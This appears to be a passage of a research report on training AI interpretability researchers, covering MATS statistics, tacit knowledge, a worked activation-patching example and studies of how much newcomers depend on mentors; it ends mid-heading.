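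The number of people applying to mentor at MATS counts against a simple version of the claim that mentors cannot be multiplied quickly. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied, and together they asked for 223 fellows, when MATS planned to admit 80. For summer 2025, 115 applied. Many people were willing to supervise, though they would not necessarily do it well. A panel of twelve advisers rated the 87, and MATS generally took those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, plus some with lower ratings to keep the research varied. Most of these people were already working in the field, so a much larger programme could run out of researchers to recruit as mentors.

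Interpretability did not grow with the programme. In winter 2023-24 it featured in 52% of the fellows' presentations. MATS thought this was too much and says it deliberately reduced the share the following winter, when it accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, and 18 of the 77 fellows (23%) worked on interpretability. In summer 2025, 11 of 71 posters (15%) were on interpretability. The share rose to 17 of 54 posters (31%) in winter 2026, according to MATS (2026), but the category now includes research on models' written reasoning as well as on their internal activity.

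Multiplying each share by the size of the cohort gives about 33 interpretability fellows in winter 2023-24, then 18, 15 and 27. These numbers are rough, because the shares are based on different measures (presentations, mentors' subjects and posters). But MATS seems to have been training no more interpretability researchers per cohort in early 2026 than two years earlier, even though the field was growing fast. This was largely a result of choices about which research to support. MATS turned away 17 would-be interpretability mentors for one cohort, and although its advisers presumably had doubts about some of them, a funder who wanted more interpretability researchers in 2025 could probably have had them.

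### Where the alumni go

MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. Two surveys give more detail about careers, but both have serious weaknesses.

In 2024 MATS asked everyone from its first four cohorts what they were doing, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The figure for all four cohorts could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are more likely to reply, so the true figure is probably below 78%.

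These categories also include people at very different stages. One respondent was in the first year of graduate school, while another had been applying for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that it was worthwhile. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research since starting MATS, but the most common publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. Eighty-two percent rated their peers as a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, compared with 72% for mentorship.

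The second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS breaks down the results for the 106 who had attended since summer 2023. Asked how MATS had helped them, respondents most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The written summary contradicts this table by putting connections and credentials ahead of skills. The employment figures also look unreliable. The table lists 94% of the most recent group at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same group at frontier AI companies, so either the categories overlap almost completely or there is a mistake. MATS warns that the respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit.

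Publication records don't depend on who replies to a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses MATS's own tracker to count the fellows in each cohort with at least one paper, and lists those who stayed for an extension separately. Over the four cohorts from winter 2023-24 to summer 2025, 134 of the 179 extension fellows (75%) had published, compared with 69 of the 116 (59%) who left after the main phase. The extra months probably help, but MATS also picks the more promising fellows for the extension, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

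Selection affects every result in this section, because MATS picks people who have already shown ability and a wish to work on AI safety, and many of them would have ended up in the field anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% chose alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose alignment research with one. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. MATS could create a control group by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and comparing those who never got a place with those who did. The two groups would still differ a little, since mentors preferred one of them, but the comparison would be much better evidence than any survey of alumni.

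A job in AI safety also requires less than being a research lead does. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could achieve within a year. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. Only 16% could found a new research organisation, the closest of the three to being a research lead. These were forecasts by people with an interest in their fellows' success. MATS staff found it plausible that one to five people would account for most of the summer 2023 cohort's impact.

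Some alumni reach that level quickly. Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow in winter 2022-23, went on to found Apollo Research, and was supervising MATS fellows by summer 2025. Lisa Thiergart, from the same cohort, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was also mentoring by that summer. The MATS mentor Alex Turner lists her and Alex Cloud among his former fellows on his website, TurnTrout. Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor in only one round. The most successful alumni can therefore go from being supervised to supervising others in two and a half years or less. But these are the alumni people mention most, so it would be a mistake to plan around them.

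### Shorter and larger schemes

ARENA, a full-time course in London that lasts about a month, teaches practical skills that fellows often have to pick up for themselves. Participants program a transformer from scratch and practise interpretability techniques on set exercises, with help from teaching assistants. The exercises are free online, and Nanda includes ARENA's tutorials in the reference files he gives his applicants. One MATS alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that they would rather have attended MATS a year later, because they had since learned more machine learning through ARENA. But the exercises have known answers, so a good student can finish the course without having to decide whether a surprising result is real.

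Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tried something closer to a surge. In the winter of 2022-23, its REMIX programme trained a large group in interpretability within weeks and set them to work in parallel on explaining the behaviour of small language models. Redwood had already developed a method for testing such explanations, so the newcomers did not have to find their own approach. This is parallel research in Soares's sense. REMIX showed that an organisation can quickly put a large group to work on interpretability once it has a method to give them. It is weaker evidence of what such a group could achieve in the long run, because the programme was short and Redwood soon turned to AI control, which aims to make models safe to use even if they can't be trusted.

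SPAR offers many projects, which mentors propose and participants work on part-time and remotely for about three months. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, so with even two people on each it would have had more participants than any MATS cohort. In one project, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to look for internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and use them to prevent harmful behaviour. Sun also mentored for MATS in summer 2025, so adding up the mentors of different programmes would count some people twice.

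Two other schemes are more like MATS. LASR Labs in London puts participants into small teams, each with an experienced supervisor, to write a paper in about three months. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do research for several months under the company's staff. Turner writes that several of his MATS fellows have gone on to the Anthropic programme. ARENA, MATS and the Anthropic programme can each count the same person as a graduate, so adding their totals together can overstate the number of new researchers.

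### A surplus of beginners

The best estimate of the total comes from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of publications on hiring and training. It puts the number of people that AI safety research fellowships will turn out in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. That is three to four times the entire 2025 workforce of the technical organisations counted in the previous section, which was 604 full-time equivalents. Even if many fellows are part-time or attend several programmes, this is far more than the field's existing organisations could employ.

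According to the review, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, making them more selective than MATS, and many also take fewer people than they have room for. Both findings come from the author's own research, which was still unpublished. Programmes that reject so many people may still have empty places because most applicants are nowhere near good enough, or because selectors set their standards too high and cannot tell who would meet them. The review leans towards the second explanation, since programmes with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. MATS's difficulty in predicting mentors' ratings also supports this explanation.

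In either case, a late funder could easily find people who want to start. The review describes a shortage of senior researchers who can work independently and supervise others, which makes employers wary of hiring juniors who will need a lot of supervision. Research managers are especially hard to find, even though they do not have to be outstanding researchers. The review still supports new training programmes if they recruit more experienced people or train for jobs that organisations are struggling to fill, and predicts that the need for junior researchers will keep falling as AI improves.

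## What is tacit knowledge, and which of an interpretability researcher's skills are tacit?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features you recognized, and drive through traffic without being able to write down the rules you follow. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on such knowledge too. If so, a funder could buy every book and paper in a field and still lack some of what its researchers know.

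Polanyi's phrase covers knowledge that is hard to put into words for very different reasons. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguished three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if someone put in the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. Examples include the unwritten rules of a language and a cyclist's sense of how other road users behave.

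In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins writes that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". An expert may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that a learner needs to hear it. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out bodily skills too, but he sees no way at present to spell out collective knowledge. Most real skills combine these kinds of knowledge. For instance, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

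Relational knowledge matters most for policy because effort can turn it into text. A funder can pay experts to write down what they have never bothered to record, and any number of later recruits can read it. Newcomers pick up collective knowledge, by contrast, only by spending time among people who have it. Interpretability requires little bodily skill beyond being quick with a code editor. A learner can't tell relational and collective knowledge apart by how they feel. Collins points out that until someone makes relational knowledge explicit, learners need contact with an expert to acquire either kind.

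### Building a laser from the journals

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it early in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The laser was small and fairly cheap. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a laser laboratory would already own much of it. Someone who had already built one of the simpler versions could build another in a few days.

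In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, one defence and one civilian, and the other five were university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. Most of the British groups had heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A journal article followed in June 1970, and papers citing it then appeared at a rate of about 13 a quarter. Drafts and internal reports also circulated. The laboratories that copied the laser had all learned from one that already had it working, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed,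 and people had to go back or phone again. Interviewees also described two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

The experts could not simply have explained more, because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found the machining impossible. But a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that better contact between laboratories would have saved about six months and £2,000 in this case.

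He gave the clearest example much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser's circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but it doesn't show how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally left the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

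The two accounts differ on how useful the journal articles were. In 2021 Collins remembered the journals as containing very good information. In 1974 he wrote that the early articles existed to claim priority and little else, and that some interviewees thought the articles would have misled anyone trying to build from them. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, and never enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist admitted to telling the truth but not the whole truth. The 1974 version is better evidence, because Collins wrote it within a few years of the interviews. It also makes the result less mysterious, since competitors were withholding some of what they knew.

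Collins now says that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. People were already writing some of it down when he wrote the 1974 paper. A recent article had given scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group was trying to build a laser from it. The group began by phoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

Collins was cautious about generalising, because he had chosen a new field with physical apparatus, where tacit knowledge would be easy to see. He also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without help. The British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in developing the more advanced design.

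The study also shows how much of experts' time it takes to pass on knowledge in person. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that demands for talks and appearances had stopped his development programme for a full year. The British defence laboratory helped most of the other laboratories, and became harder to reach as enquiries increased. If interpretability depends on the same kind of contact, a surge of newcomers would take veterans away from research just when the funder wanted more of it.

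A much longer delay followed Russian physicists' measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western researchers repeated the measurement only in 1999, some twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge. He also suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make findings easier to reproduce, so he evidently thought authors could write down some of the missing knowledge.

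### A test for tacitness

The laser study suggests testing skills in other fields by checking whether capable outsiders can reproduce the work from publications alone. If they can, the skill is codified for practical purposes, even if it feels mysterious to experts. If they can't, the next step is to find out where they got stuck, add the missing information to the instructions and have a new group try. If the added instructions solve a problem, the missing knowledge was relational. If one group after another still fails, the remaining skill probably takes practice or contact with the community.

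The test needs a clear sign of success. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins had planned to compare it with the gravitational-wave detectors that physicists were building, but he told Physics Today that he realised in 1972 the comparison would not work. The physicists were still arguing about whether a good detector should be finding anything, so nobody could say who had one. Interpretability has both kinds of task. Anyone can check whether the code for a patching experiment runs and reproduces the published numbers, but it is much harder to tell whether the published explanation of those numbers is right.

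Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over laser builders because they can copy exactly what they study. A neural network is a file, so a newcomer anywhere can download an open model and study the same object as an expert. The main exceptions are models that companies do not release. By contrast, a British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and had given up.

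### Five skills

In his 2025 advice on learning research, Neel Nanda sorts skills by how long it takes to find out whether you did well, and tells newcomers to start with those that give the quickest feedback. The table combines his ordering with the reproduction test.

| Skill | Time to feedback, according to Nanda | What a capable outsider can do from publications |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tools | Minutes to hours | Run the standard techniques on open models |
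| Designing an experiment | Days | Copy a published design, and adapt it with more difficulty |
| Noticing that a result is an artefact | Weeks | Run the checks that others have listed |
| Knowing when to stop | Weeks | Follow rules about time limits |
| Choosing a problem | Months | Extend an existing paper |

Using the tools is the most codified skill. Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, programming a small transformer and learning the main techniques, including probes, activation patching and SAEs. Free tutorials and software cover all of this. In an earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he wrote that few people were making teaching materials for the field.

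Some of the newer advice resembles Collins's point about the capacitor wire. For example, the first token of a prompt tends to produce abnormal activity, which can distort an average that includes it. A chat model that receives a prompt in the wrong format may do only slightly worse, so the mistake can corrupt an experiment without anyone noticing. Both points are easy to write down once somebody knows that newcomers get them wrong.

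Large-scale engineering is harder to learn from outside a company because companies keep their code private. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise look promising. He has little advice on how to improve except to work in large codebases, ideally alongside a more experienced programmer.

Nanda says he is not sure how to teach experiment design other than through experience, which is close to Polanyi's definition of tacit knowledge. But published experiments help a learner more than the early laser articles did, because a reader can often see the whole design and rerun the experiment. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, predicting the methods and results before reading on, and then comparing the predictions with the paper, which thousands of people could do at once without a supervisor.

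The skill of noticing artefacts is partly codified. One method for making a model forget unwanted knowledge appeared to work by pushing the model's activity in a meaningful direction. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the push was strong enough to break the model. This check is easy to describe and quick to run. The hard part was thinking to use it on this method, and the original researchers had not. Experienced researchers also miss artefacts. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-wrote in the previous year or two is substantially false.

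He gives specific time limits for deciding when to stop. Someone exploring a problem should try another approach after two hours of learning nothing, and seriously consider dropping the project after two days of learning nothing. Beginners should work in sprints of one or two weeks and then switch projects unless the current one is going very well. Following these rules takes judgement about whether you have learned anything, as well as a timer. A beginner chasing an odd result may feel that they are learning a great deal even when they aren't.

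Most people use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing problems. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah separates taste from technique and says that taste is probably the hardest to develop. Nanda uses the word more broadly, for judgement throughout a project, but agrees that coming up with good ideas takes longest to learn. He compares learning taste to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher who gets an experimental result every working hour sees about 2,000 a year, but if it takes three months to find out whether a project was worth choosing, they find that out only four times a year.

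Nanda divides taste into gut feeling, an understanding of how models work, a picture of what the field needs, and the conviction to persist. Much of the understanding of models is in papers. The picture of what the field needs is closer to Collins's collective knowledge, because it depends on what a particular community has tried, grown tired of and now wants. Nanda has tried to write this down too, listing lines of research he considers fads, including small improvements to SAEs. He says he often sees newcomers working on older topics he no longer thinks productive. But such a list goes out of date. He updated his in early September 2025, and by 1 December he had added links to posts about a much more pragmatic approach.

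Whether a skill can be put into words doesn't determine how long it takes to learn. Riding a bicycle is thoroughly tacit, but many children learn it in days because they find out at once when they are falling. A late funder should therefore worry most about tacit skills with slow feedback, because recruits would need years to learn them unless someone could give them useful feedback sooner.

Nanda says interpretability is unusually easy to learn about on your own, because it has plenty of teaching materials, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. He also says that taste is much faster to learn with a mentor, and that people without one should put off learning it. These remarks seem to conflict, but they apply to different skills. Self-study suits the tools and simple experiments, where you get feedback by running code. A mentor speeds up learning taste because they can comment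 on ten ideas in an afternoon, while testing each one might take weeks.

Nanda tells beginners who don't yet have taste to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. This lets them do useful research sooner, which helps a funder who wants to move quickly, provided that enough people have good problems to hand out. Hiring experienced scientists from other fields would only partly solve the lack of taste. Nanda thinks they can learn faster than beginners, but he warns that their existing taste often transfers poorly and can bring bad habits with it.

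### A patching experiment from start to finish

Suppose a newcomer has finished the tutorials and wants to study GPT-2 Small, an old language model that researchers often practise on. She gives it the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to", and it continues with "Mary". She wants to find the part of the model that determines who receives the bottle.

Activation patching requires a second prompt, usually called the corrupted input, that leads to a different answer. She uses the same sentence with the names Alice and Tom. The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. She copies the activity of one head at a time from the Mary run into the Alice run and records how probable the answer "Mary" becomes. Most heads make almost no difference, but one in a late layer raises the probability far more than any other.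 She concludes that this head determines who receives the bottle.

An expert would look first at the corrupted input. In both sentences, the second person named gives the bottle and the first receives it. Any head that works out the roles therefore does much the same thing in both runs, and copying its activity across changes little, so the experiment can't find it. She has probably found a head that carries the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. She should have kept both names and changed only the giver: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a bottle to". Researchers who studied this task in GPT-2 Small found that some heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and that later heads copy the name that remains.

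Published guides to patching, including two that Nanda co-wrote in 2023 and 2024, now cover the choice of corrupted input. The general rule is to change only the thing you want to study. Working out what else a change affects still takes judgement, especially for behaviours more complicated than this one.

The expert would also question the metric. The probability of "Mary" rises if a head boosts Mary over John, but it can also rise if the head boosts both names over other words. And "Mary" is already improbable in the corrupted run, so its probability can barely fall, which hides heads that push against the right answer. The usual remedy is to measure the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. The guides explain this, and a newcomer can follow the advice almost mechanically when there are two obvious answers, but when the question is whether a model's reply is deceptive,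 someone has to decide what to measure.

Next, the newcomer switches off the attention head she identified to confirm that it matters, and the model still answers "Mary". She might decide that the head was irrelevant, but in GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over when the usual name-copying heads are off. The guides include warnings about backup components, but she can't learn from them whether a model that nobody has studied has one, or how long to spend looking.

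Finally, an expert would try a simple baseline. Nanda complains that novices neglect dull explanations, such as that a first-layer component matters for every input, not just theirs. Here, the model may just be picking the name that has appeared only once. To test this, the expert could replace "gave a bottle to" with "took a bottle from". Mary now loses the bottle, but the likely answer is still "Mary". If the same heads produce it in the same way, they are not tracking who receives anything. Nanda has published the advice to try simple explanations first, but the expert has to think of this one herself.

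A careful reader of the guides would have avoided most of these mistakes, but the guides came out about three years after researchers began patching neural networks in 2020. Before the guides, a newcomer would have had to work out much of this advice alone, piece it together from scattered papers or learn it from someone who had already made the mistakes. It was largely relational knowledge until a few people wrote it down. Guides would help a newcomer less with a new method, because nobody has yet made the mistakes they would warn about.

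### Is taste a skill at all?

Luck is one way a sceptic could explain much of the talk about taste without supposing that anyone learns it. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had accomplished so much so early in his career, he said it was "mostly luck". He had entered a tiny field at the right time, and people in a fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced. Chance can also produce impressive records. Suppose 200 researchers each choose three projects at random, and one project in four turns out well. About three researchers will have chosen well every time, and people will probably credit them with excellent taste.

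Reputation could have a similar effect. When a famous researcher chooses a topic, students and money follow, and the topic yields papers whether or not it was the best choice. The enthusiasm for SAEs shows that many experienced researchers can be wrong at once. Nanda, who worked on SAEs, now thinks they were not the breakthrough he had hoped for.

Taste may instead be mostly talent. Nanda accepts that talent is important, but thinks people largely learn taste. His evidence is his own experience and that of the people he has supervised. He selected those people from a much larger number of applicants, so they might have improved quickly under any supervisor, or alone.

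If the sceptics are right, funders who start late have less to worry about, because luck and reputation need no training and talented people can be hired at any time. The sceptical view seems weakest for noticing artefacts, because an expert who suspects a flaw can run a check to find out. It is harder to dismiss for choosing problems, where success takes months to judge and depends partly on how many other people take up the problem.

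A fair measurement would use projects whose results nobody knows yet. Nanda's online training phase would suit this, because each round ends with roughly 16 short projects. The organisers could collect a written plan for each project on the first day and remove the names. Veterans, beginners and able scientists from other fields would then estimate each project's chance of producing a finding that holds up. The measurement would need several rounds to get enough projects, and it would have to include the failed ones, since most failures are never published in a journal.

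If veterans predicted better than both other groups, their advantage would come from something other than general scientific ability. To show that they had learned it, the organisers would need to retest beginners after a year of research and compare them with similar people who had spent the year doing something else.

The people judging the results should not know the predictions or be the participants' mentors, because otherwise the test might measure only agreement with a mentor. Nanda recommends guessing what your mentor will say before you ask, which is a sensible way to absorb someone's taste, but he also warns that many mentors may have bad taste. To test how well participants spot artefacts, the organisers could plant known mistakes in a set of experiments, then count how many each group found and how often it raised a false alarm.

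Nobody seems to have done either test with interpretability researchers. MATS has mentors' ratings of its fellows, but a rating of someone's overall work combines taste with diligence, coding ability and other things. The nearest attempt was in natural language processing, where in 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed experts pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on standard benchmarks. The experts were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance, while a language model trained for the purpose was right 64% of the time. This casts some doubt on the assumption that experienced researchers can recognise a promising idea when they see one, though comparing two methods for the same task is only a small part of research taste, and the experts might do better with problems they knew well.

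## How much does a newcomer depend on a mentor?

When a MATS fellow works with a well-known researcher and then gets a good job, there are at least three possible reasons. The mentor may have taught the fellow something that would have taken much longer to learn alone. The mentor may have picked someone who would have succeeded anyway. Or the employer may have trusted the mentor's recommendation, regardless of what the fellow had learned.

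The problem a late funder faces depends on what mentors mainly do. If they mainly teach, a shortage of mentors limits how many good researchers funding can produce. If they mainly select people, the funder needs a better entrance test. If they mainly vouch for people, employers need another way to decide whether to trust a stranger, such as a paid trial.

Random assignment would be the best way to tell how much mentors improve newcomers' work and how much they select stronger newcomers. A programme could admit 100 people, give them all the same stipend and computing, assign mentors to a random half, and compare the two groups' work two years later. To rule out the effect of recommendations, the judges would have to assess the work without knowing who had trained whom. MATS can't currently do this because mentors choose their own fellows. The best studies in other sciences use events that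 took senior researchers away for reasons unrelated to the people they were training or working with.

### When professors disappeared

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsions to measure how much doctoral students in mathematics depended on their professors. Within two years the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors were 18% of the total but had produced 47% of recent output, weighted by citations.

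Waldinger studied 690 people who received doctorates between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' results changed in departments that lost strong professors with how they changed elsewhere. This removes any permanent advantage of a famous department, such as attracting good students. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' work. The table shows the effect of raising quality by one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical department was from the average.

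| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little over half the average. Excluding Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves, made no difference to the results. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that the dismissals did the most harm to students whose own supervisors had been highly cited, so the supervisor seems to have mattered as well as the department.

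Selection can't easily explain these results, but they don't separate the effect of a supervisor's teaching from the effect of a supervisor's recommendations. Most of the dismissed professors left Germany quickly, so they could neither supervise their students nor help them get jobs there. Lifetime citations are probably the best evidence for teaching, because a supervisor can't easily arrange for strangers to cite a student's work decades later. But a student who gets a university post through a recommendation has more time to write things worth citing. Some students also lost a supervisor partway through a dissertation, which is worse than never having had that supervisor. The study compares better professors with worse ones, so it can't show how students would have done with no supervision.

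Established scientists seem to have coped much better. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) looked at physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even outstanding ones, made them less productive. The abstract of another version of the paper suggests that this is because professors have professional networks outside their university, which doctoral students don't yet have.

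Losing a collaborator was more serious. In a draft of the same research, Waldinger (2009) estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Only scientists who had published with the lost coauthor in the previous four years were affected. The abstract of the published version gives only the result for departments, so the coauthor figures deserve somewhat less weight. Still, they suggest that a funder should not expect much from putting newcomers in the same building as veterans unless they also work together.

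*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) gives a similar but smaller figure. After 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output showed a lasting fall of 5 to 8%. The study covered 5,267 star-collaborator pairs. To allow for ordinary career ups and downs, Azoulay and colleagues matched the bereaved scientists with similar ones whose star collaborators were still alive.

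They also tested whether stars mainly help people through their connections. If so, the scientists who lost a star with good connections to the main US funder of medical research should have suffered more than the others, but they didn't, and neither did the star's former trainees. The largest losses were among people working on closely related topics, as one would expect if they had been getting ideas from the star. But everyone in the study already had a faculty post, so the study can't show whether a star's recommendation had helped them get the job. Azoulay and colleagues point out that they measured the influence of peers on one another, not the effects of mentoring.

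A loss of 5 to 8% is small enough for a trained researcher to carry on. Together with Waldinger's results, this suggests that people depend heavily on senior researchers while they are learning and much less afterwards. Mentors can therefore move on to new people without doing much harm to those they have already trained.

### Great mentors or great students?

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, had no such event to study, so they relied on careful matching. They used records of who trained whom in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. According to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Uzzi's business school, the data covered 37,157 scientists and 1,167,518 papers from 1960 to 2017. The researchers compared students of mentors who later won a major scientific prize with students of mentors who had similar records but no prize. As Gaskell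 (2020) explains, they counted only students who had trained before the mentor won, so the prize itself could not have attracted better students or impressed their employers.

The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field, according to a later summary in *Mentorship, memory, and honor*. The most successful students moved away from their mentor's research topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor.

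Uzzi and his coauthors think this means that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to come up with a research question. If students were mainly learning about a subject, those who stayed in it should have done best. But the researchers didn't measure whether tacit knowledge was passed on; the explanation quoted in *The essence of excellent mentorship* (Roberto 2020) is that they "believe" it was. Perhaps the students who could succeed on a new topic were more able to begin with. Good students may also recognise an excellent scientist years before a prize committee does, in which case restricting the study to the years before the prize would not remove selection.

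If Uzzi and his coauthors are right, a newcomer to interpretability could learn a good deal from an excellent physicist or neuroscientist, and there are many more of those than interpretability veterans. But Neel Nanda warns that taste from other fields often transfers poorly, which is a reason to doubt this.

The best evidence that selection matters comes from economics. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) linked roughly 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities to their advisers and later publications. Students of prolific advisers published more. If the advisers caused this, a university's graduates should have published more on average when it employed more such advisers. If strong students were simply choosing prolific advisers, the average should have stayed about the same, because one adviser's strong student is another adviser's loss. They found much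 weaker effects for whole universities than for individual students, which suggests that a good part of the advisers' apparent success was selection. The evidence of a real effect was strongest for advisers who published a lot themselves, while writing papers with an adviser made no difference.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Waldinger's. He compared departments across a whole country, including some with only two or three professors, after a sudden and enormous loss. Angrist and Diederichs compared eight of the best universities in the world, where even a less prolific adviser is likely to be a competent economist. Students may benefit greatly from having a good adviser but gain little more from having a famous one. If so, a late funder could use many competent mentors instead of a few famous ones.

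Few studies compare people who have a mentor with people who don't. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies that made this comparison among students. The average correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19, so mentoring accounted for about 4% of the variation. The correlation with dropping out was weaker, at −0.11. Those averages probably include a lot of mentoring that was much less intensive than a MATS fellowship, but they suggest that assigning someone a mentor doesn't do much by itself.

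### What employers want from a mentor

In AI safety, a mentor's recommendation matters. For *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They said too few senior people could supervise others, even at organisations with money to hire. Employers therefore looked for people who needed very little supervision. To find them, they gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, ahead of interviews, credentials and even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, according to one complaint, every professor says their students are brilliant.

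A mentor's reference is partly evidence of skill, since the mentor has watched the newcomer work for months. It is more useful to an employer who knows the mentor. If the field expanded suddenly, many mentors would be new, and employers would have less reason to trust their references. Good trainees might then struggle to get hired even if their teaching had been excellent.

Some of the people MATS spoke to said a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could work independently or had only done well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would get less research done. A short trial could partly replace a reference, but it is unlikely to reveal independence if three months can't.

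Three months may also be too short for the training itself. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as graduate students and then as postdocs, and found that their postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than their graduate mentors did. This may be because people keep learning important things from mentors years after they start, or because the postdoctoral mentor writes the reference for the first permanent job.

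The MATS interviews are weak evidence. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also runs the kind of programme that the findings favour, and ends its account by asking for donations. The interviews covered AI safety as a whole, including policy jobs, so an interpretability team might give different answers. Internal headcount limits, not a lack of supervisors, stopped some large organisations from hiring more staff. MATS did a similar exercise in 2024, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, with 31 interviews. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

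Still, the finding about references is believable, because employers were describing their own behaviour. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said much the same in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks people now need technical skill, a good piece of finished research and a reference from someone trusted, and that it is very hard to get ahead without these.

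A newcomer can learn from one person and get help finding a job from another. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied medical researchers with early-career awards from the US government. The researchers associated help with papers and grants mainly with their research mentors. Help with their careers was more likely to come from other people, such as sponsors who put their names forward and contacts who introduced them to others. These are self-reports, so they are only a rough guide. If the same is true in interpretability, people other than the few veterans could handle introductions and job applications, leaving the veterans more time to teach.

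### Researchers who started without a mentor

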